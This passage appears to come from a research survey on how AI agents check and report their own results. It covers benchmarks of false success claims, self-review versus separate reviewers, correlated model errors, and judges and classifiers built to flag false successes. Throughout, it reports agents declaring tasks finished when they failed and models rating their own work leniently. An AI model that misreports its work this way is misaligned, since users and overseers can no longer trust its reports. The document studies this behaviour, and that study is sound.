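Broader evidence indicates that summaries influence what agents do. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. This count alone doesn't show that the entries were false, since successful agents presumably follow their summaries too. Omissions can also cause harm. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had partly verified one of three candidates, Tom, who was the right answer. The summary left him out, so the agent investigated someone else and never returned to him.

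The case study recommends keeping each command's exit code with its output, marking the results of interrupted commands as unconfirmed, and checking claimed results against the saved files. In the July case, that check would have required opening only one file.

### Reaching the goal and declaring it reached

Agents that act in physical spaces, real or simulated, often have no file to open, so they must judge the result from what they see. *Done, But Not Sure* describes a benchmark that separately measures whether an agent achieves its goal and whether it correctly declares the goal achieved. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, split equally among eight types, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. At each step, the agent gets an image from its own viewpoint but no signal that its last action worked. The agent has 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task type, and must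 end with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open".

A program then checks the simulator's final state and computes two scores. W is 1 if the goal holds and 0 otherwise. B is 1 only if the goal holds and the agent has sent a matching report. The average of W − B over all tasks is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal but didn't correctly report it.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly declared (B) | Main reporting fault, as a share of all tasks |
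| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report, 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report, 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report, 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report, 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL correctly declared that it had done so less than half as often as Doubao. In 201 of the 399 tasks in which InternVL reached the goal, it kept going until it ran out of steps.

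An agent's reports can be unreliable even when the difference between W and B is small. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in more than two-thirds of all tasks, but its difference is only 4.1 points. Most of these false reports don't affect W − B because the agent hadn't reached the goal. An agent also gets no credit in B for honestly reporting "fail". Across the ten models studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal.

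In one type of task, the agent only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp is on or off. GPT-5.4 had the object's state in view at the end of 92.8% of these tasks but gave the right answer in only 72.0%. Answers in the wrong format can cause part of such a gap. RoboBrain2.5-4B, for example, scored zero because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "on" or "off".

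The researchers also tried telling the agents after each action whether an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it correctly declared almost all of the additional successes. The feedback made Claude Sonnet 4 more cautious but not much better at recognising success. The share of tasks in which it made false reports fell by 23 points, but its B rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

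*CodeActionBench* tested newer models on simulated robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of 75 attempts, admitted failure in 14 of them and claimed success in three. Claude Opus 5, in the benchmark's own scaffold, failed 38, admitted failure in 14 and claimed success in 13. The other failed attempts hit a time or tool-call limit before the agent made any claim. False claims made up 5% of Astra's success claims and 27% of Opus 5's. These numbers are small, and the two models used different scaffolds, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. The agents also received feedback about contact and movement that agents in the first benchmark did not get, so it is hard to measure progress since the older models.

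### How browser and desktop agents judge their own results

Yin and colleagues ran each of BreakingWeb's 519 tasks twice, first on a normal website and then on one with a planted problem, such as a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. A competent user could work around every problem. The pass rate of the six main agents, which included Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 22.9 percentage points lower on the altered sites. In 75% of their failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Between 54% and 85% of the altered runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent.

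Those rates are a poor estimate for ordinary websites, because the researchers planted the problems to expose weaknesses. The rates may also include runs in which the agent was honest, because Yin and colleagues count a run in which the agent stops with a change missing even if it doesn't say that the task is done.

People coped much better than the agents. Their pass rate on 140 tasks fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt and by 5.7 points when they repeated the task. On tasks where the planted problem mainly tested whether the user checked the result, people passed 85%, while the six agents passed between 20% and 41%. The comparison is approximate because the agents attempted a larger set of these tasks.

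Agents also often claim success falsely when no problems have been planted. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 tasks that a system of desktop agents had failed. The system claimed success in 111 of them and gave up or ran out of budget in the other 14. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the best model handled only 25% of impossible tasks correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that agents tend to imagine success, though a low score doesn't by itself show what the agents claimed.

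Han and colleagues tried to improve this judgment by having their agent list the conditions that should be visible on the screen if the task is complete, and check them as it works. When every condition seems to hold, a separate call to the model compares the result with the original instruction. On a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, the system solved 71.67% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 68.81% without these checks, a difference of about ten tasks. When the screen can't show whether a requirement has been met, the agent has to choose a visible substitute, which Han and colleagues acknowledge may not be good enough.

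## Adversarial self-critique and separate reviewers

Han and colleagues added a simple critic, a separate model call, to their desktop agent. Developers can choose how much a critic shares with the agent that did the work and whether it can test anything itself.

### Four ways to arrange a review

In the simplest arrangement, the agent critiques its own work in the same conversation. When the billing agent finishes, the scaffold adds a message such as "Assume this change contains a bug and find it." The agent can still see its instruction, its reasoning and every tool result. It writes its criticisms, then either edits the code or explains why the criticisms don't matter. This takes little extra compute because the scaffold can reuse the computation the model has already done on the conversation.

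The same model can also review the work in a fresh context. The scaffold opens a new session and gives it the changed code, with or without the developer's instruction. This session doesn't include the billing agent's argument for its version of the billing rule. The reviewer returns a list of suspected faults, usually with a location and severity for each, and the billing agent decides which to fix.

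A model from another developer can also review the work, using the same material. It may have knowledge that the first model lacks, but it may also flag correct work as wrong because it is unfamiliar. The agent then has to work out whether each objection is valid.

Any of these critics can have tools, for example to run the date function for a customer who joined on the 31st or to query the waiting charges. A critic with tools can return evidence with each finding, such as a command and its output, and the agent can rerun the command before changing anything. Even if the critic is the same model as the agent, it can obtain facts the agent never had.

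### How a model rates its own patch

Models are more lenient towards work that appears on their own side of the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The model rated the patch either in the same reply or when the user asked in the next message. For comparison, a fresh session rated the same patch when it appeared in the user's message. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked.

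The researchers compared the ratings using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the ratings separate the two groups perfectly. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh session, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next message, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The bias raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones.

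Ratings depended much more on where the code appeared in the conversation than on who the model was told had written it. In fresh sessions, a given model's average security ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias also affected ratings of actions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh session, but 0 after it had leaked the document.

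Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so the bias may be stronger or weaker after hours of work. An AUROC of 0.99 suggests that the wrong patches were easy to recognise. They prompted for a rating, so an instruction to attack the work might offset some of the leniency.

### Fresh sessions and other models compared

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several of these arrangements on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, divided equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in the same session or a fresh one, and three models from other developers also reviewed them. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

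In the table, recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
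| Claude, fresh session with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Reviewing the work twice in one session was significantly worse than reviewing it once in a fresh session that contained only the work. None of the other reviewers in the table differed significantly from the fresh-session reviewer.

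Song later withdrew a claim from an earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review*, that a fresh session also beat a single review in the original session. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in the first of three runs but 23.7% in the third. One of the self-review runs also had unreliable records, with 92% of its findings appearing word for word in the script that had written the result files.

This seems to conflict with the large benefit that Khullar and colleagues found from a fresh session. The results may differ because Song asked for a list of faults, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a score. A lenient model can easily give a high score, but a request for faults pushes it to look for some, whether or not the session is fresh.

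The table's percentages are more useful for comparing reviewers than for estimating how well any of them would do in practice. If a reviewer found a real error that nobody had planted, the program counted it as a false alarm. Many of Claude's fresh-session reviews were in English, but the program compared findings with Korean descriptions, so it may have scored those reviews too low.

One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two fresh Claude reviews, but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews. In the first run, the mixed pair found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while the two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). On the pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. Much of the gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer.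 The first run was also Claude's best by a wide margin.

Which reviewer did best seemed to depend on the material. On code, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than any other model. On tutorials, every version of the cross-model review did better than every version of the Claude review. Song did not test these differences for significance, and could not compare the cost per error found because only the Gemini reviews had token counts.

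The evidence for using another model is stronger when the task is to judge a single answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model answered a problem, and a second, the verifier, labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

The researchers measured the verifier's usefulness by its gain, defined as

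gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model gets 60% of problems right, and 75% of the answers that the verifier accepts are right, drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one should raise accuracy by 15 percentage points, with no limit on attempts. The verifiers' measured gains were closer to the gains predicted this way when the researchers allowed ten attempts than when they allowed three.

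Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

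### Why reviewers miss the same errors

A reviewer model is most useful when it catches errors that the author model missed. It often misses them too, because both models learned from much of the same text and picked up the same misconceptions. Their errors are then correlated, meaning that one model is more likely to be wrong when the other is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer. This was more common among accurate models and models with shared characteristics. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

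Shared errors limit what an agent can learn from polling many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

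Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable because a surprising event makes everybody wrong in the same direction, but that applies to human forecasters too.

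A second reviewer helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first, as happened in Song's experiment. In the first run, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 94 × 86 ÷ 150 = 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65. Some errors were probably hard for any reader to see, so shared training need not explain the whole difference.

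The author and the reviewer may also rely on the same misleading evidence. If the billing agent's script printed "12 rows updated" while connected to the test database, a critic that reads only this output has no reason to doubt that the live charges changed, however it was trained.

Models also tend to favour their own output when they review it. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 recognised its own text and favoured it. They also cite work that attributes this preference to familiarity, because models tend to score predictable text more highly. A fresh session removes the cues from the conversation, but the code still looks like something the model would write.

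### Faults that aren't there

A critic can also report faults in correct work, especially if the prompt assumes there are some. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to decide without running the code whether each solution met the written requirement.

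Jin and Chen asked models whether code was correct, using three prompts. The first requested only a yes or no, the second added an explanation, and the third added both an explanation and a fix. The models often rejected correct code, and more detailed prompts led to more mistaken judgments. Jin and Chen think that asking a model to explain and repair code encourages it to look for something to repair. They suggest running the original code and the proposed fix through the same tests, so that the critic has to show that its fix improves something.

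Other false alarms come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Song sorted the 1,995 false alarms from the cross-model reviews by keyword and attributed 187 to the reviewing model's assumptions. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because of such a gap. Checking the documentation would settle many of these objections.

A hostile critic may also apply a stricter standard than the task requires. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist used a second model to attack mathematical claims, and its objections included differences in convention and calls for unnecessary generality. The economist treated each objection as a lead to investigate, and warned that the critic's failure to break a claim doesn't prove it. Both models might miss the same faulty step.

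False alarms waste the time of whoever has to check them. OpenAI's code review team, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of reporting a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a reviewer's finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If half the findings are correct, each saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average, but if only one in ten is correct, each loses 8 minutes. With these figures, the reviewer saves time overall if more than about 21% of its findings are correct.

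OpenAI's team accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. An agent is less likely to ignore a critic, but it may spoil correct work if it acts on every finding. Models often spoiled correct answers when they reviewed their own work without new information.

### Judges that only read the record

A critic can also judge a whole run by reading its trajectory. Advani tested how well such critics could tell false successes from real ones, using 295 of the customer-service runs described earlier, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, real successes and honest failures.

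Five models judged whether the agent had completed the task, each giving a confidence from 0 to 1. Advani converted each verdict and its confidence into a score for how likely the run was to be a false success. A verdict of "not completed" with a confidence of 0.9 became a score of 0.9, while "completed" with the same confidence became 0.1. The AUROC is the probability that a false success gets a higher score than a real one.

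The judges worked under five conditions. In three, they read the full record, the record without the agent's closing message, or a version with all the agent's prose removed. In the other two, they read the full record and either went through a checklist or examined the conversation turn by turn before answering. In a sixth condition, three of the judges received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the expected actions, which the agent never saw.

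| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full record | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
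| Task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No result was above 0.65, and many were close to chance. With about 100 runs of each kind, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction, so the smaller differences mean little. Some of these judges are old, and a newer model might do better.

Advani concludes that the judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. The best evidence comes from a small experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures, while the tool calls stayed the same. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the rewritten runs, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45.

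Removing the agent's closing message, or even everything it wrote, left the judges almost as weak, so confident language can't be the whole explanation. The judges rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes in all five conditions, including those without the closing message. They may have picked up other signs of an honest failure, such as a tool call that transferred the customer to a person.

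Advani also reports that the judges' best AUROC on AppWorld was only 0.54, but this low score doesn't show that they missed failures. All 200 AppWorld runs were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures, and the AUROC measures how well the judges separated the two groups. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, so a judge that correctly answered no every time with the same confidence would score 0.5. The share of runs that each judge wrongly passed would be more informative.

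### What a simple text classifier can detect

On the customer-service runs, much simpler classifiers did better than the language model judges. Advani trained them on labelled examples to recognise words and two-word phrases that were more common in false successes than in real ones. On tasks absent from the training data, two versions reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83. The second version takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a language model judge.

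Hiding the 30 most important words and phrases barely changed the classifier's performance, and it still did well when trained without the closing messages. Evidently it had learned other patterns that tend to accompany false success, besides the phrases that Advani used to label it.

These patterns didn't transfer well. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A classifier trained on conversations from an earlier version of the benchmark, with models from 2024, reached 0.73 on the newer conversations.

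A company could use the classifier to choose which runs a person should examine. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani says that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review, but this comparison is biased against the judge because false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The classifier still has a higher AUROC than the judge, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

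The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld doesn't show that it can tell true reports of success from false ones, because the test included no successful runs. The classifier used the sequence of calls to separate failed runs in which the agent wrote "success" from failed runs in which it wrote "fail". A monitor could make that distinction by reading the status the agent wrote.

Neither the judges nor the classifier checked the database. If two conversations had the same wording but the refund went through in only one, the classifier couldn't distinguish them, while a reviewer with access to the refund records could.

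### Reviewers that can test the work

Critics that can only read may agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular flaw. Some of these agents had been instructed to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Reviewers with tools also did better at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could read the whole repository and run code. With the extra evidence, the second reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, whereas stricter instructions usually improve one of these at the expense of the other.

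In deployment, the trained reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These edits don't prove that the comments were right, since authors may have accepted harmless suggestions, but developers evidently found many of the comments worth acting on. The company that makes the reviewer reported these results.

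The Codex reviewer and the agent that writes the code run on the same model. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computing budget, it still caught a large share of known serious bugs, using far less computation than the agent had spent writing the code. But as the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people, so a review with little computation may be less reliable on the agent's own work. The test used only bugs that earlier reviews had found and people had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many other bugs the reviewer missed.

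In a 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, an engineer at Anthropic had one agent build an application in stages and a second agent review it. The reviewer operated the application through a browser, as a user would, and checked its database. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what the finished work had to do. The level editor for a game-making program, for example, had 27 criteria. If the work fell short on any of the reviewer's grading standards, the builder received a detailed account of the faults and tried again.

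A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The system with a reviewer produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the system with a reviewer also had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so the reviewer may not explain all of the improvement.

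The reviewer needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it found real problems, decided they were minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested the obvious features and missed faults elsewhere. It was lenient even with access to the running program, but the engineer found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make the builder criticise its own work.

With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer cut the review to a single pass at the end. The model could now do many parts of the job reliably by itself, so reviewing those parts added overhead with little benefit. The reviewer still found important faults in the parts near the limit of the model's ability.

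## Checks that repeat the agent's misreading of the task

A reviewer with tools can find out what the agent's program does, but it still has to compare that with an understanding of what the program should do. If that understanding comes from an agent that misread the task, even a thorough check will repeat the misreading.

### Last quarter's invoices

On 10 August 2026, a clerk asks an agent for a file of last quarter's invoices. The agent takes this to mean April to June. But the company's financial year starts on 1 February, so its last quarter ran from May to July, and those are the invoices the clerk wants.

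The agent writes a database query for invoices dated from 1 April to 30 June. It writes a test with four made-up invoices, dated 31 March, 1 April, 30 June and 1 July, and expects the query to return the middle two. The test fails because the query stops at the start of 30 June and misses everything issued later that day. The agent fixes this, and the test passes.

Next, the agent reads the output. The file holds 420 invoices, dated from 1 April to 30 June, and a separate count in the live database gives the same number. Finally, the scaffold prompts the agent to assume its work contains a mistake and find it. The agent looks for duplicates, cancelled invoices and time-zone errors, finds none, and reports that the file is complete.

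Every check worked as intended, and one caught a bug, but the file includes April's invoices and lacks July's. Most of the file is right because May and June belong to both quarters, so the clerk could easily glance at it and miss the error.

Agents have trouble with plausible wrong values even when they haven't misread the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with planted tool faults in which agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value that looked believable. The invoice agent is in a worse position, because the wrong dates are the ones it expects.

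### Why more checks stop helping

Let m be the chance that the agent has misread the task in a way that none of its checks can detect. Let e be the chance that it makes some other error when it hasn't misread the task, and d the chance that a single check catches that error.

A wrong result can pass in two ways. With probability m, the agent misread the task, and no check reveals it. With probability (1 − m)e, the agent understood the task but made another error, which each check misses with probability 1 − d. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance of a false pass is therefore

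m + (1 − m)e(1 − d)ⁿ

The table uses made-up but moderate values: m = 0.08, e = 0.30 and d = 0.60.

| Independent checks | Chance of a false pass | Share of false passes due to misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 64% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 82% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 97% |

The first few checks help a lot. After that, almost all the remaining false passes come from misreadings, and the chance of a false pass never falls below 8%. Adding a fourth check would lower it from 9.8% to 8.7%, while keeping three checks and halving the number of misreadings would lower it to 5.8%.

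These are shares of all tasks, and the share of success reports that are false is higher. Suppose the checks never reject a right result and the agent admits failure whenever a check fails. It then delivers a right result in 64.4% of tasks. After three checks, about 13% of its success reports are false, and further checks would never bring that below 11%.

The formula overstates how much the checks help, because it assumes that they miss errors independently. If the author and critic tend to miss the same errors, the second term would fall more slowly.

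*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person questions a language model and keeps a running measure of the evidence for a claim. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. For an ordinary error in the table, q is 0.4, so each pass multiplies the evidence by 2.5, and three passes multiply it by about 16. If the agent has misread the task, its checks pass the false claim every time, so q is 1 and further passes add no evidence.

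So the agent's checks can strongly support the claim "this file holds the invoices from April to June" but give almost no support to "this file holds the invoices you asked for". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that an agent state what it checked and where, separately from its confidence and whether the result is correct. In the invoice job, the clerk would probably spot the mistake on reading "checked against all invoices dated 1 April to 30 June".

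The value of m depends on the checks as well as the task. If one of the checks uses a fact that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the task, such as the accounts department's total for the quarter, it can detect some misreadings, and m falls.

### Proving the wrong thing

A mathematical proof that a program is correct has the same limit. The proof shows that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A model that writes the specification from an ordinary request can misread the request, and the proof will still succeed.

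*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that writes both a program and its specification, then has software try to prove that the program meets the specification. The system counts a result as a success only if the proof succeeds and a separate check accepts that the specification matches the request. That check is a judgment and can be wrong. It is needed partly because an easy way to repair a failed proof is to delete the requirement that the program doesn't meet. The system's repairs helped only when the researchers prevented such deletions.

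*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested models in the same way on 400 programming problems. Here too, some programs passed verification against the model's own specification even though it left out some requirements.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes the same mistake with a solver, a program that searches for the best solution under a list of constraints. If the model silently drops two of a problem's nine constraints, the solver finds the best solution under the remaining seven and reports "OPTIMAL". The agent then has, in the paper's words, "no failure signal to feed back". Other errors came from unstated conventions. For example, a table might use −1 or 0 to mean "no connection" with no explanation in the problem description, much as the clerk didn't mention when the financial year starts.

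An agent can also test its check and still miss an error if the test leaves out the same detail as the check. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write programs that judge other agents' work. On a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a judging program with a list of permitted actions, but left out a permitted query about a customer's past disputes. It also wrote an example of a correct run to test the program, and that example left out the query too. The test didn't run to the end, but it could not have exposed the omission even if it had. The program then rejected all nine correct runs in the benchmark's hidden test. If an agent forgot a prohibition in the same way, its program could pass a run that should fail.

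Persistent checking can make the damage worse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a case in which researchers planted a false rule about which files a repository should track, along with an instruction to keep checking. GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the rule as its definition of finished work, and its successful checks then served to "verify and stabilize the wrong objective". Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 saw the same evidence but followed the project's own documentation and left the repository alone. Because the rule was planted to mislead, the case is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it shows that an agent can sometimes correct a misreading from documents it already has.

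### Weak checks in DeployBench

Some agents checked the wrong thing in DeployBench, the installation benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Each of its 51 tasks gives the agent a research paper, the paper's code and a fresh Linux machine. The agent must install everything needed to run an experiment from the paper. A hidden evaluator then runs a short version of that experiment and examines the output.

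Five models attempted every task, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. In 102 of the failures, the agent stopped on its own before reaching a time or step limit. The agent also had to write a status in a file. It wrote "SUCCESS" in 60 of these 102 runs, "PARTIAL" in 32, and neither in the other ten.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures in which the agent stopped by itself | Of these, reported SUCCESS | Of these, ran only a shallow check |
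| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 42 | 17 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues also count the "PARTIAL" reports as mismatches with the evaluator, but many of them were probably honest. In one, GPT-5.4-Mini couldn't adapt an old storage program to modern libraries, and said so.

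The three strongest models stopped by themselves less often, but whenever they did so on a failed task, they reported success. If GPT-5.3-Codex also reported success in all 26 of its solved runs, then 12 of its 38 success reports, or about a third, were false.

In 86 of the 102 failures, the agent ran what Wang and colleagues call a meaningful check, such as a training command or one of the project's own programs. The researchers attribute the failures to "self-validation drift", in which the agent tests the wrong target, uses a weaker check than the evaluator's, or misses a requirement specific to the task.

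The paper's main example is AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task without retraining all its parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's code library, wrote a test around a toy model, saw it pass and reported success. When the evaluator ran the project's own training script on 64 examples, it stopped immediately because it needed a missing package that the toy model had not used.

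The AdaLoRA failure looks more like a weak check than a misreading. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a more thorough check of the same kind would find the error. If the AdaLoRA agent had tried more of the project's code, it would have reached the training script and found the missing package. The invoice agent could test every day from April to June and would still find nothing wrong. In the formula, a weak check has a low d, which the agent can raise by checking more thoroughly, while a misreading belongs to m.

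The agents' instructions also encouraged weak checks. They called for "a simple smoke test" (a quick trial to see whether the software runs), suggested a small demo, and ruled out running the paper's full experiments. Using a toy model was a reasonable but low-effort way to follow these instructions.

DeployBench therefore can't supply a value for m. Wang and colleagues don't count wrong targets, weak checks and missed requirements separately. Their distinction between shallow and meaningful checks is also unclear. They class toy examples as shallow, but they count all of GPT-5.3-Codex's checks as meaningful, including the one that used a toy AdaLoRA model.

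For weak checks, one recommendation is that the agent use the paper and the code to work out what the evaluator would probably run, then run a small version of it. This is sound advice, but it depends on the agent reading the paper correctly.

### Acceptance tests written by somebody else

The people who want the work can write tests before the agent starts and use them to decide whether to accept the result. Someone in accounts might specify that the file must include a certain invoice from 15 July and exclude one from 15 April. The agent's first query would fail both tests.

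But the person has to choose invoices on which the two readings differ. A test that used only invoices from May and June would pass under either reading. An accountant at this company may not think to test July, since "last quarter" has only one meaning there. Checking against the department's own total for the quarter would be better, because it would expose the wrong dates even if nobody had foreseen that mistake.

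A model can also write the tests in advance. *HERA* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, writes its verification rules before an agent attempts the task, then checks whether the rules reject incorrect and incomplete results. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar method, Self-Grounded Verification, in which a model sets the completion criteria before it looks at the agent's trajectory.

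Like a test written before the patch, criteria written before the work can't be fitted to the result. But if the model assumes calendar quarters, it will write April to June into the criteria as well as the result. Wu and colleagues point out that a new test can cover more of a program's behaviour and still be based on the same reading of the problem that produced the faulty patch. They recommend recording who wrote a test separately from whether the agent could see it, because hiding a test from the agent doesn't make the test's expected result right.

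*Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes a checking program from the task and the starting state of the environment, without seeing a reference solution. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, the system also receives the task author's statement of what the task is meant to test. Real users rarely supply such a statement, so results there may overstate how well such a system would judge an ordinary request.

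Earlier corrections can partly replace such a statement. *LiveAsset* (2026) describes a system that learns a user's intentions from the user's past corrections. Before the agent sends a reply, a checker compares the result with the relevant intentions and returns it for revision if it falls short. If the clerk had once explained the company's quarters, the system could catch the mistake in August, but it couldn't catch it the first time. The check also comes after the agent's tool calls have taken effect, which is early enough to correct a file of invoices but too late to stop an email.

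### A reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's interpretation

A scaffold can also hide the agent's reading of "last quarter" from the reviewer, as happens when a fresh session receives only the request and the work. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) includes such a prompt for mathematics. The reviewer sees the problem and the claimed answer, but not the working, and must solve the problem from scratch before comparing answers.

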